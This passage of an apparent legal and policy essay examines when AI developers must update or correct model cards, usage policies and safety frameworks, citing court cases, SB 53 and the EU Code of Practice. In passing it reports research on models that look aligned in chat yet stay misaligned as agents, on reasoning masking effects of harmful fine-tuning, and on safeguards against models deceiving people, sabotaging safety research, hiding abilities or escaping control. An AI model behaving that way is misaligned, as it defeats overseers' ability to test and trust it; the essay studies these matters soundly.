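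The product built around a model can matter as much as the model's version. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o both in ChatGPT and through the API, which businesses use to connect the model to their own software. In ChatGPT, it referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often and showed roughly half as much harmful behavior. OpenAI's documentation indicated that the underlying model was the same. If so, the difference came from something around the model, such as the system prompt or a filter. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and the ChatGPT version behaved slightly worse, so one can't assume that the consumer product is always safer.

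The evidence on new tools is less direct. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their misaligned model further safety training with chat-style questions. According to Kaplan, the model then looked aligned in chat tests but was still misaligned in tasks where it worked as an agent. If a developer tests a model only in conversation and later gives it a web browser and access to files, the published results may be a poor guide to how it will use those tools.

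More computation per answer can raise a model's measured ability without changing its weights. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-4 for only a yes or no, it classified 59.6% of their numbers correctly, compared with 84.0% when they asked it to reason first. The same could presumably happen with a dangerous ability. If a developer reports a model's abilities at one level of reasoning effort and later adds a higher one, the reported figure may be too low for the current product.

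Giving a model less computation can also make its documentation untrue. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. He then tested them for traits such as self-interest, asking, for example, whether they would take more access or resources than a task needed. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, the harmful training had no detectable effect on its answers until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, its behavior shifted steadily as that share grew.

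Reasoning for a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text) hid most of the shift. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text appeared to hide about half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate. He found no sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since its reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers.

Kaplan induced the change on purpose in two models far smaller than the leading ones, so Claude or GPT-6 may not behave this way. But companies turn reasoning down to save time and money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. A safety result obtained with reasoning on may not hold for a customer who has switched it off.

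### When the model stays the same

Kaplan's experiment can also illustrate a different problem, in which a developer publishes a false statement that it honestly believes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, tests it with reasoning on, and writes in the card that the training did not make the model more self-interested. Customers can turn reasoning off from the first day. Three months later an outside researcher turns it off, repeats the test, and finds a clear shift. Neither the weights nor the system has changed since release, so the statement was already wrong when the developer published it.

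This calls for a correction rather than an update. If the developer had added the switch for turning reasoning off only in the third month, the statement could have been true of the product at release and become untrue that month, and the developer would have had a duty to update it. The researcher's result would be the same in both cases, but the cases differ in when customers could first get the behavior he found.

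A developer that looks for outdated statements by reviewing its list of changes will miss a statement that was already false at release, because no change made it false. A correction also concerns everyone who has relied on the statement since release. If the developer presents the new result as an update, a hospital that adopted the model in the first month will think the model was safe until the third month, and will have no reason to review what it told patients in the meantime. A court that rejects any duty to update may still require a correction, as the Seventh Circuit did in *Stransky*.

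A faulty test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions began answering everything with a single letter, even requests for dangerous information. The program that graded the answers marked many of these letters as unsafe. A developer that had published those grades would have to correct them, even though the correction would make the model look safer.

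Such corrections do happen. Chen and colleagues corrected their own test by adding composite numbers, while the two GPT-4 snapshots stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall note that xAI used its Grok 4.1 model card to explicitly correct an error in its earlier reporting.

A different result on a second test does not always mean that the first was wrong, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan reports that when Chen and colleagues put the same questions twice to the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the answers differed on a few percent of them. A small difference between two runs may be noise that needs no correction.

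A dated result, such as the 980 refusals in March, can also remain true after a harder test. The developer would need to correct only a broader conclusion it drew from that result, such as a claim that the model refuses nearly all harmful requests.

The hardest cases involve abilities that nobody knew how to bring out. Suppose a developer writes in 2026 that its model cannot find a certain kind of security flaw, and in 2027 someone invents a prompting method that lets the same model find such flaws easily. If the developer meant that the model lacked the ability, the statement was false from the start and the developer should correct it. If the developer meant that nobody could get the model to do this with existing methods, the statement was true in 2026 and the new method made it untrue. The developer could avoid the ambiguity by saying in the model card which methods it had tried.

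## Usage policies and safety commitments that change

Developers also publish rules for their customers, such as "do not use the model to design weapons," and promises about their own conduct. Rules and promises are neither true nor false, so no change to a model can make them untrue. But readers form beliefs based on both, and those beliefs can become false. For example, a buyer may believe that a company will never release a dangerous model without a certain safeguard because the company promised not to.

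### Intention, promise and practice

Safety frameworks often contain sentences like this invented one: "We will not release a model above level X without safeguard Y." A developer that publishes it reports a present intention and makes a promise. It also implies that it currently tests its models for level X and that any model it already sells above that level has safeguard Y.

The intention, the promise and the practice can fail at different times. Suppose the company's executives privately decide in March to release their next model without the safeguard if a rival does so first. The company no longer has the intention it published, but it hasn't broken its promise. The practice changes in June, when an engineer who knows nothing about that decision switches off the safeguard on a model already on sale because it slows down the answers. The company breaks the promise in September, when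 it releases the new model without the safeguard.

A broken promise is not in itself a misrepresentation, and enforcing a promise normally requires a contract. A company that posts a safety framework on its website usually has no contract with its readers to follow it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice, but it is harder to show that the reliance was reasonable when the company has warned that it may change the policy.

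The duty to update applies more naturally to the intention and the practice, because both are facts. Lord Justice Bowen made this point about intentions in *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a case about company directors who misstated how they meant to use money borrowed from the public. He said the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

### Two changes of mind

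Those directors never had the intention they claimed. English courts have disagreed about speakers who were honest at first and then changed their minds.

In *Traill v Baring* (1864), a life insurer asked another company to take on part of a risk and said it would keep part itself. This was reassuring because an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to choose its customers carefully. Before the deal was complete, the insurer passed on its own share too, without telling the other company. The court set the deal aside. Lord Justice Turner said that someone who has led another person to act has an "imperative duty" to tell him about a later change that might affect what he does.

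In the divorce case *Wales v Wadham* (1977), the wife had told her husband several times that she would not remarry. He agreed to pay her a lump sum of £13,000 instead of regular maintenance, which would have ended if she remarried. By the time they settled, she had decided to marry someone else but did not tell him. The judge refused to undo the settlement because, in his view, she had stated her intention honestly and had not represented that she would never change her mind. The House of Lords required disclosure in a similar divorce case in 1985, but it relied on a special duty that spouses owe to a court approving their settlement and did not address the general point about intentions.

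The two decisions are hard to reconcile completely, because the insurer and the wife both concealed something that affected what the other side would pay. One difference is that the insurer had already carried out its new plan, so the facts had changed as well as its intention. The insurer had also described how it would handle the risk it was asking someone else to share, whereas the wife was talking about her private life, and it is well known that people who say they won't marry sometimes change their minds.

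A safety framework seems closer to *Traill*. A developer asks customers, governments and the public to accept some risk from its models, and tells them how it will limit that risk. The developer itself decides whether to change that plan, and it has no privacy interest like the wife's in keeping a change to itself. The comparison is weaker if the developer has only started to consider a new plan, or if it only ever said that it hoped to do something.

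In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, described its voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". He used stronger language about embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's, writing that Anthropic had "committed" to having them.

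Anthropic could resume releases in the spring without breaking a promise, since a company can pause without promising how long the pause will last. But any page where it still said releases were on hold would then be false. A rival that had slowed its own work in response to the pause would want to hear about the change before the next release. Under the reasoning in *Traill*, it would have a fair complaint if Anthropic had encouraged it to slow down and then said nothing.

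### Misleading statements without fraud

Consumer protection law avoids some of these difficulties. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim.

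The date of a statement matters less under section 5 of the FTC Act than under Rule 10b-5. A claim on a company's website can mislead a customer who reads it today, even if it was true when the company posted it. Private individuals can't sue under section 5, but most states have similar laws that their attorneys general, and often consumers, can enforce.

The FTC applied the section to a changed policy in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had told customers in its privacy policy that it would not sell or rent their personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it started renting the information to marketers, including details of customers' children. It then rewrote the policy to allow the rentals and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones.

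The FTC accused Gateway of deception for renting out the data while still telling customers that it didn't. It also said that applying the new terms retroactively was unfair, and that Gateway had broken its promise to notify customers of the change. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The sum was small, and the case is important for the FTC's reasoning, though the settlement meant that no court tested it.

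Twenty years later, FTC's *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) addressed AI companies directly in a post subtitled "Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive". The agency was concerned that developers short of training data would turn to their users' data. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the main warning, against adopting "more permissive data practices" and telling consumers only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The agency cited Gateway as an example.

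It is unclear whether the FTC still stands by the warning. A post of this kind is not a binding rule, and in 2025, under new leadership, the agency took down several of its earlier posts about AI. A company would still be unwise to treat those removals as permission, because the warning rested on section 5 and earlier cases, and the state laws don't depend on FTC posts.

The larger problem with applying the post here is that it was about data. Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024), a law firm's note to its clients, treats it as guidance on privacy policies. Retroactive changes to data terms are so objectionable because customers can't take back data they have already handed over, whereas a customer who dislikes a new safety policy can stop using the model. But he has to know about the change first, and a hospital that has built its night service around a model can't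 stop using it immediately.

Consumer law also exists to protect customers, while much of a safety framework concerns disasters that would mostly harm other people. A developer could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons. California's highest court took a broader view of company statements in 2002, when it let an activist sue Nike under the state's consumer laws over what it had said publicly about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court allowed the suit because Nike had made the statements partly to keep its customers. The parties settled before trial. A developer that advertises its safety record to business customers would struggle to argue that the record is unrelated to sales.

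### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida is now suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a law of this kind, the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. In the *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers although the chatbot often makes false claims and has encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide. The state wants a court to stop the alleged practices and hold Altman personally liable.

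Most of these allegations concern statements that Florida says were misleading from the start. If so, the statements would need correcting rather than updating. But the state also treats some of OpenAI's statements as ongoing, writing that "to this day" the company represents safety as core to its mission.

Florida's complaint describes a change in OpenAI's intentions. At its founding in 2015, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to the complaint, this promise lasted until March 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors up to a hundred times what they put in. It removed that limit in October 2025. OpenAI can reasonably answer that it announced these changes publicly. The insurer in *Traill* would have had no trouble if it had also disclosed its change of intention.

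OpenAI used to say in ChatGPT's settings that the memory feature, which uses details from earlier conversations, made ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat". By June it had changed this to "more relevant and personalized", but Florida still quoted the old wording in a footnote. Revising a statement protects a company against future readers who might rely on it, but people can still claim that the old version misled them.

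### Two policies, before and after

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On January 10, OpenAI published a rewritten policy without the reference to the military. Under the new version, users still could not "develop or use weapons" or injure people. In its list of changes, OpenAI said it had made the policy clearer and added guidance for particular services.

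The Intercept noticed the missing words two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company said it had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed such work.

The old rule stopped applying on January 10, and the conclusion many people had drawn from it, that OpenAI did not let armed forces use its models, became untrue. A user who read only the list of changes would have kept that belief. The new policy may well have been clearer, but OpenAI's explanation comes close to a half-truth because it left out the change that mattered most to many readers. If OpenAI had already been serving military customers while the ban was in place, its position would have been worse, and much like Gateway's.

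Anthropic has made larger changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy but documented them better. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

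Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version it listed as of December 2, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments".

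When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said that its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but considered this contrary to the spirit of the policy. In the new text, it adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

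Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally and replaced it with narrower ones. For example, it will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its practice changed much less. It still says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. A reader would have needed an update if they remembered the promise to pause, but not if they remembered only that Anthropic filters dangerous biology requests.

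Anthropic published the new text with its reasons. It keeps the old versions online, most with a marked-up copy showing what changed, and its own rules require it to publish a revision by the day it takes effect. The reasoning in *Traill* would require no more than this, because notice lets people know about the change before they act again. It doesn't help someone who has already acted, such as an employee who turned down another job because of the promise or a legislator who thought a law was less urgent.

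Smaller revisions can be easier to miss. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand by excluding sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk, and that may be right. But someone who had read the policy in April and heard in late May that the new model met ASL-3 would have thought it was secure against more people than it was. A company can change what a name like "ASL-3" refers to without changing the name, as it can with a model alias.

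The July revision had a similar effect on a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Readers had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up the work but only offset a slowdown, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not. A statement in a system card that a model is below the threshold therefore rules out less than a reader of the earlier policy might think. A developer that revises its policy can change the meaning of a system card without changing the card or the model.

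Anthropic also described an April revision of the same threshold differently in two places. On its web page, it wrote that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it said much the same but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". Anyone who relied on the web page had less reason to compare the old and new versions of the policy.

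Anthropic's current policy contains something close to a voluntary duty to update. When the company describes a safeguard in a risk report, it commits to either keep its practice consistent with the description or report noteworthy changes. It will generally report them in the next risk report, which can be up to six months later. That delay may be acceptable to a researcher studying the company but too long for a customer who depends on the safeguard.

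Anthropic keeps a dated record of its goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic set a target date of January 1, 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. It completed the goal on October 6 and moved it to the archive on October 19. The stated confidence makes the original goal hard to mistake for a promise, and the record lets anyone check whether Anthropic later made a goal easier.

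### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

The framework called for special safeguards at this level, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of failing to put these safeguards in place before the release, and therefore of violating SB 53, the California law that holds large developers to their published frameworks.

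OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating for cybersecurity alone required these safeguards for any use of the model inside the company. Its "intended meaning" was that they were necessary only when the rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI promised to make this more explicit in future versions of the framework.

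OpenAI's reading rests on a sensible idea, that a model that is good at hacking but loses track of long tasks is less likely to succeed in escaping or sabotaging research. The company told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Some results in the card support this. The model solved none of the challenges that the security firm Irregular used to test whether it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI also said that its monitoring of internal use suggested a low tendency toward misalignment.

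But other results in the card suggest that the model could work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI wrote that its performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore could not show that the model lacked this ability, especially as an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

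Critics also rejected the claim that the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the case as part of a pattern in which companies seem to set aside commitments that conflict with a release.

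OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project's reading was right, OpenAI had probably not met its own requirement.

### Whether a later document can reinterpret an earlier promise

When courts interpret a contract, they generally ask what a reasonable reader would have understood from it at the time, not what the writer privately intended, which only the writer may know. If the wording has two meanings, they often choose the one less favorable to the party that wrote it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning applies, because only OpenAI could have written the sentence more clearly.

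Whether OpenAI's note was a correction or an amendment depends on how an ordinary reader would have understood the framework before February 5. If the framework was ambiguous, as OpenAI says, the note corrected a potentially misleading sentence, and OpenAI owed that correction as soon as it noticed the problem. If the framework plainly required the safeguards for every model with a High rating, the note was an amendment. OpenAI was free to amend a voluntary policy for later models, but the amendment could not show that it had kept its original promise for this one.

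Earlier decisions would help settle which it was. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had applied the narrower reading to a previous model rated High for cybersecurity, but GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to receive that rating. Drafts of the framework or internal discussions from before the model existed might also show what the company meant, but outsiders can't see them.

The timing counts against OpenAI. The disputed safeguards concerned use inside the company, which normally begins before a public release, so a note published on release day probably came after the use it was meant to explain. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, and that seems right. Anyone who finds a promise ambiguous just as it becomes inconvenient has good reason to clarify it before acting on the easier meaning.

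Anthropic used a similar explanation in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its policy. It had changed one of its tests for autonomy without revising the policy, and noted that an "ambiguity" in the old text could be read as requiring a revision. It had also finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic said that in both cases it "fell short" of the full letter of its requirements. The new policy clarified the text and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, but Anthropic did not claim that it had complied all along. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance.

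OpenAI also published its clarification in a poor place. Someone who wants to know what the Preparedness Framework requires will open the framework, and wouldn't expect the answer to be near the end of a system card for one coding model. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards" and didn't mention an exception. A dated note in the framework itself would have reached the people relying on it.

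California's attorney general could decide to test OpenAI's reading in court. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

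## What AI laws already require

The European Union and California have laws in force that require AI developers to publish or report something again after certain listed events. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to revise every published statement that becomes untrue.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of such models so far, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

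The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report gives only the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the part outside evaluators played, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

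Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish anything when it changes a model that only its own staff use. But a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

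A large developer must also publish its safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law does not define the term.

Under SB 53, the 30 days start when the developer changes the framework, not when it changes a model. The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says a company must update the framework "within 30 days of any material change", which a reader could take to include changes to models.

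But a large developer must also comply with its framework. If the framework describes a filter for dangerous biology requests and the company removes the filter without first changing the framework, it breaks the law that day. This is stricter than a duty to update, because the company has to keep the description true and can't just announce later that it no longer is. However, the 30 days allowed for publishing a change leave a gap. A company could adopt and start following a new framework on March 1 but leave the old one public until March 31. Anthropic's rule of publishing policy revisions by the day they take effect avoids this gap.

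A company's framework under California's SB 53 may not be its best-known one. OpenAI's framework for the law is its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which overlaps only partly with its Preparedness Framework. In its May announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). If a promise appears only in a company's voluntary policy, the company can probably drop it without giving California a justification.

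### Who decides what is substantial

The legislature let large developers decide when a modified model needs a new transparency report, but each must explain in its framework how it decides. This fits the rest of the law, which the Assembly committee said "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each set their own test and must comply with it. Anthropic has proposed that a future federal law also require updates after substantial modification.

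Whether a developer must publish a new report after an update depends heavily on how it defines a substantial modification. Suppose one developer counts a model as substantially modified only if retraining makes it more capable of helping someone build a weapon. A second developer also counts any large fall in the rate at which the model refuses such requests. Both then release an update that doesn't make the model more capable of helping but makes it refuse far less often. Only the second developer has to publish a new report, although both developers' customers face the same change. The first developer's definition would miss much of what cheap retraining changes.

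It is also unclear whether removing a filter or adding a tool produces a modified version of the *model*. SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", and a filter is arguably part of that system. But the law identifies a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which a filter doesn't affect. The second argument seems a little stronger to the extent that the rule is about training. It would be odd, though, if a developer could remove the main safeguard on a dangerous model without having to publish a new report. A company could settle the question for itself by listing such changes in its framework.

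A company's published documents don't necessarily show how it decides whether a change is substantial. If the October changes to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were substantial, SB 53 required something like the new document OpenAI issued, but OpenAI could have published it even if they weren't.

Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to tell anyone what they count as substantial. If they get it wrong, they don't face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which applies only to large developers.

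### A true statement left online

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. It covers system cards, blog posts and voluntary policies as well as the documents the law requires.

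The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The ban would not cover a false statement about how a model responds to talk of suicide, even if a hospital relied on it.

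The law also exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The committee lists this exemption among the concessions to the bill's opponents, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Suppose a developer truthfully writes in its January system card that every public version of its model runs behind a filter for dangerous biology requests. In June it removes the filter from one product but leaves the card online unchanged. The developer knows that the statement is now false and that it concerns the management of catastrophic risk. Does the exemption still protect the developer?

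One reading is that the exemption covers the statement, because the exemption depends on how the statement "was made", and it was honest and reasonable when the developer made it in January. The Seventh Circuit read similar words in Rule 10b-5 this way in *Stransky*. The structure of SB 53 also supports this reading, because the legislature named the events after which a developer must publish again. It would be surprising if the legislature had also created a much wider duty to update, with no deadline, inside a ban on false statements. And since legislators added the exemption to narrow the ban, a court might hesitate to read it in a way that widens the ban.

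On the other reading, the developer is still making the statement in June. This is the idea of a continuing representation from *With v O'Flanagan*, and it is most persuasive if the developer links to the card from the product's sales page. A company that knows it has removed the filter can't in good faith keep telling buyers it is there. To qualify for the exemption, a statement must also be "reasonable under the circumstances." Even if good faith is judged as of January, those circumstances could include the ones in which people now read the statement. The exemption would still serve its main purpose of protecting honest mistakes.

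The first reading fits the law's wording better, at least where nobody at the company has touched or reused the card since January, but the second better fits the purpose of a transparency law. They lead to different results only when the developer knows about the change. If the filter had stopped working without anyone noticing, the developer would be safe under either reading, unless it was unreasonable not to check.

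A developer has limited room to rely on the first reading. Copying the sentence into its next model's card, or repeating it to a journalist, would count as a new statement. If its legal framework also includes the filter, removing the filter breaks the duty to comply with the framework, and the good-faith exemption does not apply to that duty.

### Keeping documentation up to date in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to an ordinary duty to update. It requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation is for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and for "downstream providers", the companies that build the models into their own AI systems. Some open-source models are exempt.

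Developers can show that they comply by following the European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its *Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies that sign the Code to update their documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model. They must keep previous versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market.

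Old versions of documentation help show what a developer knew or told people at a particular time. If a model contributes to an accident in 2029, officials could compare the documentation from before and after an update to see whether the developer had changed its account of the model's limits. They might not be able to do this if the developer had overwritten the earlier version. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. It requires a developer to keep, for five years, unredacted copies of material it has redacted, but not to keep old transparency reports publicly available.

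The European rule doesn't directly benefit most readers, because the Code only encourages signatories to consider making the documentation public. Downstream providers are entitled to the relevant parts of the latest version, and to other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days of asking. But the Code does not clearly require a developer to contact a firm that received an earlier version. If a firm built a tool for sorting patients' messages in March and the developer revised the documentation in June, the firm may have to ask to learn of the change.

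### The Model Report

The Code has stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report on each such model. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

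The duty to update starts with a justification the developer writes before release. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold".

In a hypothetical case, a developer might argue that its model is safe to sell because a filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology requests in tests and only vetted laboratories can use the model without the filter. It could add that the argument would fail if the rate fell below 95% or if it gave anyone else unfiltered access. Stating these conditions in advance settles some questions that a court would otherwise have to decide later. O'Flanagan never said how far his takings could fall before he should tell his buyer. A developer might choose conditions that are unlikely ever to arise, but it has to show its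 list to the AI Office, and there are reasons for an update besides those on the list.

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or are going to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
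3. The way people use the model, or the systems that contain it, have changed materially or are going to.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. Other developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, or have made the old tests less valid or much better tests available.

The second and third grounds cover most of the deployment changes that SB 53 does not clearly cover. A developer that adds a higher reasoning effort level, or builds an always-on agent on a model that previously only answered questions, has to consider whether its old justification still holds, even if the weights are the same. The fourth ground can apply before anything has gone wrong with the developer's own model. The fifth covers corrections as well as updates, because a new prompting method can show that the assessment was wrong even when the model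 has not changed.

All five concern systemic risk, so a change that does not affect systemic risk does not require a documentation update. For example, a change that made a model ruder to customers would not require one.

The deadline for updating the report depends on whether the developer caused the change. Suppose a developer plans to give a model on the European market a web browser on March 15, and the browser materially changes what the model can do. The developer must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before that date, though it can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If an outside researcher finds a way past the model's filter on March 15, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem.

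That second deadline depends on what a signatory knows, as the duty in the older sales cases usually did, but a signatory can't protect itself by failing to check, because Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor its models after release, partly to find out whether an update is necessary. If it uses a model in its own products, it must monitor the model there too. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

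For its most capable models, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, even if no event has triggered one. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory has identified. These exceptions apply only to the six-month rule, so a serious incident could still require an updated report on an unchanged model.

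Each updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the report changed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards have changelogs, but readers often have to work out the reason for a revision themselves.

The developer must then give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. The developer can take up to 15 business days longer if it supplies an interim report with the main justification and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. So customers may start using a changed model before officials have read the full report, even though the developer has to complete its analysis before making a planned change.

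Measure 7.6 is the most complete duty to update in any of these laws, but the developer owes it to a regulator, and the public may never read the updated report. A signatory can give the AI Office access through a public link, or use a secure channel and publish only a summary. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its European safety framework. The AI Office could learn in April that a safeguard has weakened while a hospital is still relying on the January system card.

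### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it substantially. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act copies its framework requirements from California's SB 53. It also requires a transparency report like California's, which the original act did not.

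The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same trigger for a new transparency report as California's law, the same 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework, and the same ban on false statements, with the same good-faith exemption. The argument about a true statement that becomes false will therefore arise in New York too. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it, so developers have more statements to comply with under New York's law.

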